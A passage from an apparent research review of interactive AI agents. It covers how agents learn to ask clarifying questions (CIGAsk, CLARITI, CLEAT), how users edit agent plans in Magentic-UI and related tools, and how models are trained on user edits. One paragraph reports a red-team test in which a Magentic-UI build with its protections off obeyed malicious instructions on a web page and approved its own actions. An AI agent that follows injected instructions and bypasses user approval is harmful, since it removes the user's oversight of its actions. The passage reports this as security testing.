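| Without the ambiguity reward | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
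| Final answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

CIGAsk's clearest result is about when to ask. The ambiguity reward is mainly what gets the agent to ask. Li and colleagues credit the reply score with making the questions more useful, because without it, F1 on the requests where the agent asked falls from 0.768 to 0.700. That is plausible, but the two versions asked about different requests, so these F1 scores aren't directly comparable. The same model also writes the questions and uses the replies, so the gain could come from writing better questions or from using the replies better.

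Even there, the agent is less selective than it appears in the table. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, and at that rate about three in five of the requests the fully trained agent asks about would be clear. The same training gave a much better balance on another base model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. At the same 16% rate, only about one in six of the requests it asked about would be clear.

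Li and colleagues ran each version once, so small differences may be chance. For example, F1 was 0.702 with an ambiguity reward of 0.1, which is worse than the 0.736 with no ambiguity reward. The effect was larger when the model being trained replaced the frozen copy and scored its own questions as it changed. F1 fell to 0.607, well below the result with no reply score.

ACT's published F1 on PACIFIC is 0.681. CIGAsk reached 0.709 with the same base model, Zephyr-7B, though the two evaluations followed different protocols.

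A relevant question can still fail because the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this when training CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions about underspecified bug reports. A simulated user answers the questions from the full report, and a separate coding agent tries to fix the bug using those answers.

Using the success of the fix as the reward would have meant running the coding agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions, and the result would not have shown why a question helped. Vijayvargiya and colleagues average four cheaper scores instead:

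- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- Diversity is the share that don't closely resemble other questions, including ones about other bug reports.
- Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the full report, which stands in for what the person reporting the bug would know.
- Task relevance is the average importance of the kinds of information requested.

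A set of questions that fails one stage gets no credit for later ones. The order of the stages matters because a question that the report already answers would otherwise score well on answerability. Answerable questions tend to ask for something that the user can see or do, such as sharing a stack trace (the program's record of where it failed), whereas few users could say in what order the program's internal components run.

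Vijayvargiya and colleagues set the importance weights by removing different kinds of information from bug reports and estimating how strongly each kind predicted success. Across 700 cases, the coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with full reports to 23.7% with incomplete ones. Error information, such as stack traces and error messages, had the largest weight (0.34), compared with 0.105 for a description of the expected behaviour. The confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking is tentative. The researchers argue that people most often omit information of only moderate value. Their text gives expected behaviour as the most common omission, but their table gives error information, which would undercut the argument.

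They tested CLARITI on 250 bug reports:

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, full report supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

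CLARITI leads GPT-5 by three bugs, so the two are effectively tied, but CLARITI needed two fewer questions per report. The coding agent was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the questions. This is good evidence of better asking, but the design does not test whether agents use answers better or act better without asking.

Only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same share as GPT-5's. That is roughly one answerable question per report for CLARITI and nearly two for GPT-5. CLARITI probably got more from each answerable question because 26.4% of its questions asked for error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. CLARITI also sometimes asked nothing, as on one report where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions.

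### Comparing asking with carrying on

Suppose the agent asks the traveller when she has to arrive, but would have booked the morning flight anyway. ACT can still count the exchange as a winning example if the dataset labels the request as needing a question. CIGAsk rewards the agent for asking about an ambiguous request, and again if the reply raises the probability that the frozen model assigns to the right flight. CLARITI's reward would favour the question because it is relevant and she can answer it. In CLEAT, Huang and colleagues give the question no credit on average, because they compare the result of asking with what the same agent would have achieved without asking.

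They define the value of a question as

$$g(h,z) = Q(h,z) - V(h)$$

where $h$ is the history and $z$ is a piece of information to ask about, such as the arrival deadline. $Q(h,z)$ is the expected outcome if the agent asks about $z$ and then carries on, and $V(h)$ is the expected outcome if it carries on without being made to ask. Any cost that the benchmark sets for asking comes off the outcome.

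The usual value of information assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of the answer, whereas $g$ depends on what this particular agent would do with it. If the agent ignores the answer, $g$ is zero, or negative if asking is penalized. An agent that carries on without being prompted can still ask questions later, so prompting it to ask something it would soon have asked anyway adds little value.

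CLEAT trains two things together: the policy that carries out the task and a small controller that predicts $g$. Each round of training works like this:

1. The method takes a point in a task, with a fixed history and a fixed hidden goal. A separate component lists up to six things to ask about, and its list doesn't depend on the goal.
2. The method chooses two of them. The first choice favours questions that the controller rates highly. The second ignores the controller's ratings, so that questions it underrates also get tested.
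3. The current policy completes the task five times from that point, twice carrying on, twice after asking the first question and once after asking the second.
4. Each question gets a label, which is the average outcome of the runs that began with it minus the average outcome of the runs that carried on.
5. The controller learns to predict these labels from the history and the question, without seeing the hidden goal.
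6. The policy learns from the outcomes of the same five runs, and the next round starts with the updated policy and controller.

Suppose one of the two runs that continue without asking books the right flight and the other doesn't, so their average is 0.5. Both runs that ask about the deadline succeed, so that question's label is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The one run that asks about the airline fails, so that question's label is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, even though the question probably did no harm. Labels from so few runs are very noisy. If every run had an even chance of success, a label comparing two runs with two others would have a standard deviation of 0.5. The controller becomes useful only by averaging over many comparisons.

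For the policy update, each run that begins with a question gets an advantage equal to its outcome minus the average outcome of the runs that carried on without asking. Each run that carried on is compared with the other one that did. The two runs with the deadline question therefore get +0.5 each, the run with the airline question gets −0.5, and the two runs that carried on get +1 and −1. If both runs that carried on had succeeded, the deadline question's advantage would have been zero. GRPO would still have given it a positive advantage, because GRPO compares each run with the average of all five, and the failed airline run lowers that average.

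The controller's choices also affect how often each question appears in the training data. To stop this from skewing the update, the method averages the runs for each action and multiplies the result by

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\rho(a)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy would have chosen action $a$ itself and $\rho(a)$ is the probability that the method included it in the test. Huang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias on average at a given history. The proof doesn't cover the limits on the size of each update that they also use in practice.

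The labels have to be fresh because the value of a question changes as the policy learns:

$$g_{t+1} - g_t = (Q_{t+1} - Q_t) - (V_{t+1} - V_t)$$

A question becomes more valuable as the policy gets better at using the answer, and less valuable as it gets better at managing without one. Huang and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a simulated traveller asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained policy copied the phrase into a malformed search, while the trained one found a suitable itinerary. In the second, a user wanted a script to average a column in a data file but didn't say which column. The untrained policy always used the first, while the trained one let the user choose a column by name, which made the question less necessary. These cases are hand-picked, but experiments also support the need for fresh labels. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating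 the controller while the policy trained, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tested.

The main experiments used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and simulated users. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings across four benchmarks. Its biggest leads over the best alternative were on a travel-planning test (63.7% against 50.5%) and on recognising which requests are underspecified (84.0% against 77.5%). Some other leads, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom customer service, are within the variation between runs. CLEAT also led in two settings that neither the policy nor the controller had trained on, a guessing game and a test of recovering details missing from a user's request. At least some of what it learned therefore carries over to new kinds of task.

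Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain to choose which questions to test during training. On airline customer service, the agent's success rate was 23.3%, compared with 26.7% with no guidance and 35.0% with predicted values of $g$. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. Information gain helped in four of the six settings, but never as much as predicted value.

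Correct final answers were a poor guide to whether the agent's questions had worked. On AskMind, a set of problems with missing information, the trained agent answered 48.4% correctly but recovered all the missing information in only 34.9%.

The advantage over GRPO on the same problems shrank from 8.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter model to 2.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. On AskOverconfidence, a set of requests with false premises, the advantage stayed at about 2.5 points. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with far larger models.

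CLEAT also outscored a version of ACT on AskMind, 48.4% to 45.3%. But that version used a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas ACT normally replaces them with the model's own replies during training, so the comparison isn't much of a test of ACT itself.

### What the policy learned without the controller

When the trained agent is in use, the controller chooses the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. It repeats this after each answer. Once no question looks worthwhile, it hands the rest of the task to the policy. All of CLEAT's gains could therefore come from a good controller attached to a policy that had hardly improved. To check, Huang and colleagues removed the controller after training and let the policy choose whether to ask and what to ask about. These are the average scores in percent:

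| Setting | Untrained | GRPO | Best alternative | CLEAT without controller | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| Turtle (a puzzle game) | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| Airline service | 23.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.9 | 35.0 |
| Retail service | 20.9 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| Telecom service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| False premises | 57.2 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 61.3 |

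Without the controller, CLEAT's trained policy still beat the untrained model in all six settings, but it beat the best alternative only in travel planning and, very narrowly, telecom service. In airline service, removing the controller eliminated more than half of CLEAT's gain over the untrained model.

In this test, the policy still had help from a list of things to ask about and a fixed template for turning them into questions. The list seems to have made little difference on its own. With it, the untrained model scored 28.4% on travel planning, 1.6 points higher than without it, and 57.8% on false premises, about half a point higher. A model trained with GRPO and given the same list reached 44.8% and 59.2%. Without the controller, CLEAT's policy led the GRPO-trained model by almost 15 points on travel planning but had no lead on false premises.

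The test doesn't show which skill improved. The policy may have become better at choosing questions from the list, using the answers, or proceeding without them. The travel-planning score includes credit for drawing out the user's preferences, searching correctly and making a good recommendation, so asking alone may account for part of the largest gain.

Two further experiments would help to separate these skills. One would give the trained and untrained policies the same questions and answers, to show whether training improved the use of answers. The other would prevent both policies from asking questions, to show whether training helped the policy act without answers. Huang and colleagues report neither experiment, so the evidence that CLEAT's policy improved at either skill comes mainly from individual examples, such as the airline logo and the data file.

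## How an editable plan steers an agent

The answer to a clarifying question goes straight into the agent's history, but a plan edit has to pass through several steps. The agent may redraft the plan around the edit, then has to turn the edited plan into instructions, act on them, and keep to the edit if an obstacle forces a new plan. If the agent loses the edit at any of these steps, the user's correction has no further effect.

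### From a draft to an accepted plan

In Magentic-UI, the lead agent (the Orchestrator) directs several others. WebSurfer controls a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer reads files. Each step of a plan names an agent and has a title and details. The Orchestrator can search the web while it drafts the plan, and it can consult plans saved from earlier tasks. A draft for the London trip might look like this:

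| Agent | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Find a flight | List flights from New York to London for the conference and pick the cheapest |
| WebSurfer | Book the flight | Fill in the traveller's details and complete the booking |

Short plans like this are typical. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had two steps, though some had as many as nine.

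The traveller can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, type a comment, or ask for a new plan. Suppose she changes the first step to "pick the cheapest flight that leaves on Monday morning". The Orchestrator writes an updated plan based on her version and any comments, and she reviews each update until she accepts one. Her wording may change, but at this stage she can still see any changes.

A user's approval is a safeguard only if the agent can't give it for her. Mozannar and colleagues built a development version of their agent with the protections turned off. When it read malicious instructions they had put on a web page, it logged in to its own interface and approved its own actions. None of their 24 attack scenarios worked against the default version.

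### What happens after acceptance

The Orchestrator then works through the plan in a loop:

1. It fills in a "progress ledger", which records whether the plan needs to change, whether the current step is complete, and which agent should do what next.
2. If the plan needs to change, it drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it.
3. Otherwise, if the current step is complete, it moves on to the next one, or writes the final answer if there are no more steps.
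4. It sends the instruction in the ledger to the chosen agent and starts the loop again.

Replanning depends on the Orchestrator detecting that something has gone wrong. The WebGames benchmark consists of browser puzzles that reveal a password when solved, so a missing password shows that the task is unfinished. Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9% of these tasks, which was roughly its failure rate. Few everyday tasks give such a clear signal. If WebSurfer books a flight that lands on Tuesday, the airline's website will still confirm the booking, and nothing will prompt the Orchestrator to send the plan back to the traveller.

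### Prose, programs and graphs

Magentic-UI's plans are in prose, which is easy to read and edit but leaves a lot open. "Arrive by Monday evening" doesn't settle whether 9:40 p.m. is too late. A plan could instead be a program:

```python
flights = search("New York", "London")
ok = [f for f in flights
      if f.arrives <= monday_7pm and f.price <= 1500]
book(min(ok, key=lambda f: f.price))
```

This code sets an exact deadline and budget, and the computer will apply them the same way every time. But the traveller has to be able to read Python to notice that an overnight flight on Sunday would meet both conditions. A participant in the Magentic-UI study similarly said that code could overwhelm people without a background in computer science.

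Magentic-UI's format also cannot express branches or parallel steps. The traveller can write "if the morning flights cost over $1,500, ask me about Sunday" in the details, but the loop has no rule for handling the "if". The instruction works only if the Orchestrator or WebSurfer interprets it correctly at the right moment.

Two other studies used formats between prose and code. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used numbered steps with sub-steps, and the agent turned each top-level step into exactly one action, such as setting an alarm. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represented the plan as a graph. Each box was a subtask for one agent, with named inputs and outputs, and arrows showed which outputs fed which inputs.

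These formats show more explicitly what the agent will do, but they give the user more ways to break the plan. If a user puts two actions into one numbered step, the agent may carry out only one of them. If the user deletes a box from the graph, a later box may lose an input it needs.

### Where an edit gets lost

In the 12-person study of Magentic-UI, each participant spent an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Four participants said it followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it didn't integrate their changes. Ten changed something while the agent was running, with varying success, and one of them complained that the system "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many edits failed or where they were lost, but their description of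 the system suggests three places where an edit could be lost.

An edit can lose detail before it reaches WebSurfer, because the Orchestrator writes WebSurfer's instruction for each round of the loop. If the traveller's step specifies a Monday morning departure but the Orchestrator writes only "find the cheapest flight on Monday", WebSurfer may well choose the overnight flight.

An agent can also depart from an edit during execution. WebSurfer can take several actions within one step, and it can change its approach after an error without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more in a step than its description called for. If the morning flight has sold out, WebSurfer might switch to the overnight flight within the same step. One participant asked for weekend prices and the agent picked Monday's, an error that could have happened in either translation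 or execution.

The third risk is that replanning may lose the user's edits. In the published algorithm, the function that writes a new plan receives the task, the ledger, and the old plan only up to the current step. Suppose the traveller has added a final step asking for an aisle seat, and the agent hits an obstacle while searching for flights. The new plan may omit the seat unless the Orchestrator recovers her request from the conversation. She has to approve the new plan, so she could catch the omission, but three participants wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see. Three also found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

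A user could avoid the translation problem by editing the agent's instructions directly. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, AGDebugger, which lets developers pause a team of agents, edit any earlier message between them and restart from that point. The tool can go back because it saves each agent's state before every message, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

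Eight people with experience of language models each had 30 minutes to repair a failed run by Magentic-One, the team of agents on which Magentic-UI is based. Although they had a list of the known errors, only two people got the agents to the right answer. Some edits failed because they gave the WebSurfer agent several tasks in one instruction, such as visiting three websites, when it could handle only one. Other edits had no visible effect, possibly because the model also reads all the earlier messages and may give them more weight than the edited one.

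Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a plan is a good place to intervene, because the user can correct it before the agent has built up a history that conflicts with the correction.

An edit that seems to work may have succeeded by chance, so Epperson and colleagues suggest running it several times. As with clarifying questions, measuring how much the edit helped also requires runs without it.

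Lost edits are also a problem for any system that learns from outcomes. If the traveller edits the plan and still lands on Tuesday, the edit may have been bad or the agent may have ignored it. To tell which, the system has to compare the accepted plan with what the agent did.

### What people change

The eight AGDebugger participants edited 24 messages. Fourteen edits added more specific instructions, five simplified the instructions, and five changed the plan. In one example, WebSurfer's original instructions were to find the player with the most walks in the 1977 Yankees' statistics and report his number of at-bats. The participant instead told it to sort the table by walks and report the number in the first row.

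That edit changes the method but not the goal. In the Magentic-UI study, by contrast, participants often edited plans before execution, usually to add subjective preferences. Mozannar and colleagues cite seven of the 12 participants for this. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The AGDebugger participants worked on benchmark questions with one correct answer, whereas ordering a pizza leaves room for taste. An instruction to sort the table first, unlike a pizza preference, could help anyone with a similar question.

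Like edits, users' comments on plans tend to give the fix without the reason, so the agent has to guess the reason. He, Kim and colleagues classified 178 comments that users made on their graphs. In 169 of them, the user told the system what to do, such as splitting a step in two. Only nine described what was wrong. By contrast, many of the corrections that Liu and colleagues examined named the problem but not the fix. None of the studies of AGDebugger, Magentic-UI or the graph tool tested whether edits or comments improved an agent's plans for later tasks.

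### When users make a good plan worse

*Plan-Then-Execute* tested whether people improve an agent's work by getting involved. He, Demartini and Gadiraju assigned 248 online participants to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could correct its actions during execution, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone had the same six tasks in a simulated environment. The agent's draft plan was flawed for three of them and correct for the rest.

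The table shows how often the final result was correct, in percent:

| Task | Draft plan | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Changing an alarm | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Return flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
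| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Being able to edit the plan helped with the currency exchange. The agent had put two transactions into one step and would carry out only one, so the task would fail unless someone split the step. Even then, few participants got a correct result. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so only involvement during execution helped.

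With the alarm, the draft plan was already correct, and letting participants edit it significantly lowered the success rate. Editing also lowered the average quality of all three plans that were correct at the start, from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also removed its sub-steps, so participants could easily have lost a detail that the agent needed.

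Editing didn't make people more critical of the plans, as the researchers had expected it would. In each group, participants judged correctly whether to trust a plan about half the time. They would have done about as well by trusting every draft, since half the drafts were flawed. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% of participants who couldn't edit trusted the flawed plans. Involvement in planning also significantly increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

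These results probably reflect participants' proofreading more than their ability to supply missing information. Everyone received the same task descriptions, which contained all the relevant details, so participants had no deadline or preference of their own to add. A traveller who knows she must arrive by Monday evening is much better placed to improve a plan. The success rates are also out of date, because the agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. However, the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the harm from editing may have been slightly greater than reported.

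### Changing one part or the whole plan

He, Kim and colleagues compared several ways to revise a plan. Thirteen people from one research lab each worked on eight questions, many of which began with a flawed plan. For four questions, they used a basic tool that let them comment on the whole plan or edit the plan's graph by hand. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part, or merge or split steps with the model's help.

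Participants found editing the graph easier with the extra options, rating the mental effort at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, down from 4.4. But they got only 33 of 52 answers right with the extra options, compared with 37 of 52 with the basic tool, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants also checked results less carefully as the sessions went on, which may have hidden some of the benefit of better tools.

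With the basic tool, participants felt that editing by hand matched their intentions better than commenting on the whole plan did. One compared whole-plan revision to "rolling a dice" and worried that the model would ruin parts that were already right.

A separate test without human users suggests that this worry was overdone, at least for the kinds of plan in the study. He, Kim and colleagues took 200 correct plans and broke them in various ways to make 1,150 test cases. They gave a model an instruction for undoing the damage and compared four methods: rewriting the whole plan, rewriting only the selected part, rewriting the selected part with the whole plan visible, and producing a list of edits for the software to apply.

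They also ran the repaired plans for a set of maths problems. These are the percentages that led to the right answer:

| Repair needed | Whole plan | Selected part | Selected part, whole plan visible | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86.0 | 12.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 |
| Correct a step's description | 86.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Assign a step to another agent | 86.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 86.0 |
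| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 37.0 |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| All repairs | 84.0 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 55.3 |

The methods were about equally good at correcting a step's description. Rewriting the whole plan was far better for adding a step or merging parallel ones, because these repairs also change the connections between steps, which a model given only the selected part can easily get wrong. For every kind of repair, rewriting the whole plan left an average of at least 97% of the other steps unchanged.

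The figures leave out repairs that produced an unusable plan. This mainly inflates the score for the list of edits, which failed this way in 53 of 250 cases. If these failures count as wrong answers, its overall score drops to about 44%. But a list of edits lets the user check each change.

Part of the gap may come from clearer instructions, because instructions for the whole plan identified steps by number, while instructions for a selected part did not.

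The gap was at least as wide for mistakes a model had made itself. He, Kim and colleagues collected 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo and had a much stronger model play the user. Comments on the whole plan led to a correct answer in 20 cases, while comments on a selected part did so in only one. The simulated user had to find the faulty part before commenting on it, and many plans had several connected faults.

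This suggests that the traveller should change a departure time directly in the step, but comment on the whole plan to add a stop in Paris, because the stop would affect the flights, the hotel and the dates.

Newer models' plans need fewer of these repairs. On the same 200 questions, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini produced only five. As planners improve, a growing share of edits will probably concern decisions only the user can make, including which steps she would rather do herself.

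### Steps that the user keeps

A user can also edit a plan by changing who does a step. Mozannar and colleagues describe Cocoa, a system for scientific research in which the user and a single agent write a plan together and either can carry out each step. In such a plan, the traveller could have the agent compare flights and keep the payment for herself. They say that this division is set while the plan is being written, that the agent can't hand a step to the user partway through, and that it doesn't replan once the work has started.

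Magentic-UI treats the user as another member of the team, so its Orchestrator can assign the user a step or ask for help during one, such as when a website requires proof that the user is human. The Orchestrator's instructions are to try the other agents first. Two participants wanted full control over sensitive information, while two others liked the convenience of a system that had their passwords.

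When the traveller takes over the payment, she changes the agent assigned to the step but may leave its title and details alone. Her edit shows that she wants to make the payment herself, not that the step was wrong. A system that learns from edits should therefore record changes to who does a step separately from changes to its title or details. Otherwise it might treat her edit as evidence that the plan should not have included a payment.

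## Training a model on what users changed

A developer can collect the edits users make to an agent's plans and train the model on them so that its later plans need less correction. Misra and colleagues write $x$ for the context, $y$ for the agent's response and $y'$ for the user's version, which equals $y$ if the user changes nothing. Three kinds of training can use these records, and they work under different conditions.

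### Three signals in one edit

Suppose the plan for the London trip has four steps: find the cheapest flight, book it, reserve a hotel and email the itinerary. The traveller changes the first step to "find the cheapest flight on Monday morning" and leaves the other three unchanged.

In supervised fine-tuning, her version is the target. Given $n$ records, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average value of

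$$\log \pi(y' \mid x)$$

The original plan $y$ doesn't appear in this formula, so training gives no special weight to the step she rewrote. It also reinforces the hotel step, whether she approved of it or never read it.

Preference training uses both versions. DPO gives each one a log-ratio, which measures how far training has moved its probability from the value under the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

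$$\ell(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training then looks for the policy with the highest average value of

$$\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell(y') - \ell(y)]\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling factor and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start both log-ratios are zero, and the loss, which is the negative of this average, is 0.693. Suppose training moves the log-ratio to +0.5 for the edited plan and −0.5 for the original. The edited plan is now about 1.65 times as probable as before, and the original about 0.61 times. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.1)$, or 0.644.

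DPO widens the gap between the two versions of a plan, but its formula doesn't require the edited version to become more likely. Log-ratios of −0.5 for the edited plan and −1.5 for the original would give the same loss as any other pair with the same difference, although both plans would then be less probable than before training.

The remaining signal is the edit cost $c$. If the developer counts whole steps, one change in a four-step plan costs 0.25. Misra and colleagues count words instead. They take the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other and divide it by the length of the agent's response. They then fit a model that predicts the cost of a response:

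$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,y_i) - c_i\bigr)^2$$

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a low predicted cost that also stays close to the original model:

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\bar f(x,y) + \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\bar f$ is a pessimistic version of $\hat f$. For each response, it takes the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the records about as well as $\hat f$ does. Without this precaution, the policy could drift towards strange plans for which the cost model wrongly predicts low costs because the records contain nothing like them.

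The cost contains the least information of the three signals. It would be 0.25 whether the traveller had changed the flight or the hotel, so a model can learn that users tend to change overnight flights only by comparing many plans.

### When each signal works

A model trained to copy edited plans learns to produce plans like the original model's after one round of user edits, including any mistakes the user left in.

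Misra and colleagues express the user's thoroughness as $\gamma$, the minimum probability that the user turns any given response into the best possible one. If $\pi_\star$ is the optimal policy and $q \circ \pi$ is the output of $\pi$ after the user has edited it, then

$$\lVert q\circ\pi - \pi_\star\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}} \le (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_\star\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. After training, at most a tenth of the distance remains if the user produces the ideal plan nine times in ten, but nine tenths may remain if the user does so one time in ten. Collecting more edits of the original model's plans won't remove the remaining distance.

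The developer can remove it over further rounds by training on the edits, releasing the new model, collecting edits of its plans and training again. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the distance at least halves each round, so at most an eighth remains after three rounds, ignoring errors from limited data. Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee for a procedure like this but don't test it in their experiments.

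In theory, the error of preference training can shrink towards zero as edits accumulate, even if each edit only partly fixes the response. But the training needs good coverage, meaning that the logged pairs must be informative about the responses the trained model might give. For example, thousands of edits to flights may reveal very little about hotels.

Both results rest on an assumption about users that Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

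$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the user changes $y$ into $y'$. Suppose an optimal agent would propose the morning flight four times as often as the overnight one. The traveller must then be four times as likely to replace an overnight flight with a morning one as to do the reverse. She must also have some chance of reaching the best plan from any starting point.

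Users' reluctance to make large changes cancels out of the equation if it is equally strong in both directions. With plans, it often won't be equally strong, because deleting a step usually takes less effort than writing one. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. If users delete too readily, training on their edits will make short plans look better than they are.

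Learning from cost doesn't need the balance equation. It works best when the cost function is simple, such as one that depends on a few features of the plan, and when the original model already proposes good plans reasonably often. Suppose there are two kinds of flight and the optimal policy picks the morning one 90% of the time. The coverage term in Misra and colleagues' bound is about 1.6 if the original model picks the morning flight half the time, and about 81 if it picks that flight 1% of the time. That part of the bound therefore requires roughly 50 times as many records in the second case.

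### Thorough and partial editors

Misra and colleagues tested copying and comparison on two writing tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. Both tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), whose CIPHER method stores inferred preferences as text. The articles belong to four domains, and the simulated user has different preferences for each domain, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. The agent sees neither the preferences nor the name of the domain.

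A strong simulated user edits a response to satisfy every preference, while a weak one considers only some of the preferences, picked at random each time. Both would accept the same ideal response, so they differ only in thoroughness. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails with each kind of user, then used them to train Llama 3.1 8B.

They tested each method for 200 rounds and repeated this three times. The strong user did all the editing in the tests, whichever user had supplied the training data. These are the average edit costs, where lower is better:

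| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, the results for copying fit the theory well. Copying greatly reduced the amount of editing needed when the training data came from a strong editor, but barely reduced it when the data came from a weak one. DPO did better than copying with the weak editor, but this difference may be due to chance because the results for copying varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.19).

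DPO also did worse than no training when it learned from the strong editor's summaries, with an average cost of 1.079 against 0.946 for the untrained model. A cost above 1 is possible only if the edited text is longer than the original, so at least some of DPO's summaries must have been shorter than the user's versions. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, and they trimmed the repetition before measuring the cost. They don't say whether this explains the poor result. Under the theory, more thorough edits shouldn't harm preference training.

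Training on both objectives together gave by far the best summaries, but it gave no real improvement on emails from the weak editor, possibly because the weight on the supervised part was wrong for that setting.

Misra and colleagues did not run the cost-based method because it was too hard to implement, so their case for it is purely theoretical.

### Letting new edits choose the model

No single method was best in all four settings, and a developer may not know in advance which setting applies. Misra and colleagues therefore keep several trained policies and use a bandit, an algorithm that learns which option works best by trying them. After one round with each policy, the bandit chooses the policy with the lowest value of

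$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost of the policy so far, $N(\pi)$ is how many times the bandit has used it, $t$ is the current round and $\alpha$ controls how much the bandit experiments. Suppose one policy has averaged 0.30 over 60 rounds and another 0.45 over three. In round 64, with $\alpha$ at 0.2, they score about 0.25 and 0.21. The bandit tries the second policy again because three rounds are too few to rule it out.

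This adapts the agent to a new user without any further training, but the user has to put up with the experiments. Misra and colleagues also compare the methods by how far each falls behind the best result in its worst setting. That gap was 0.159 for the bandit and 0.161 for the combined objective, so the two are effectively tied. The bandit's average cost on emails from the strong editor was slightly higher than that of any of the three policies it chose among. That must be largely chance, which shows how noisy the averages are.

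This experiment does measure later behaviour. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO did not learn during the test, so any reduction in cost came from earlier edits. The main pattern also held when a different language model with the same hidden preferences played the test user, but the experiment did not test users with other preferences.

### Edits based on facts the model never saw

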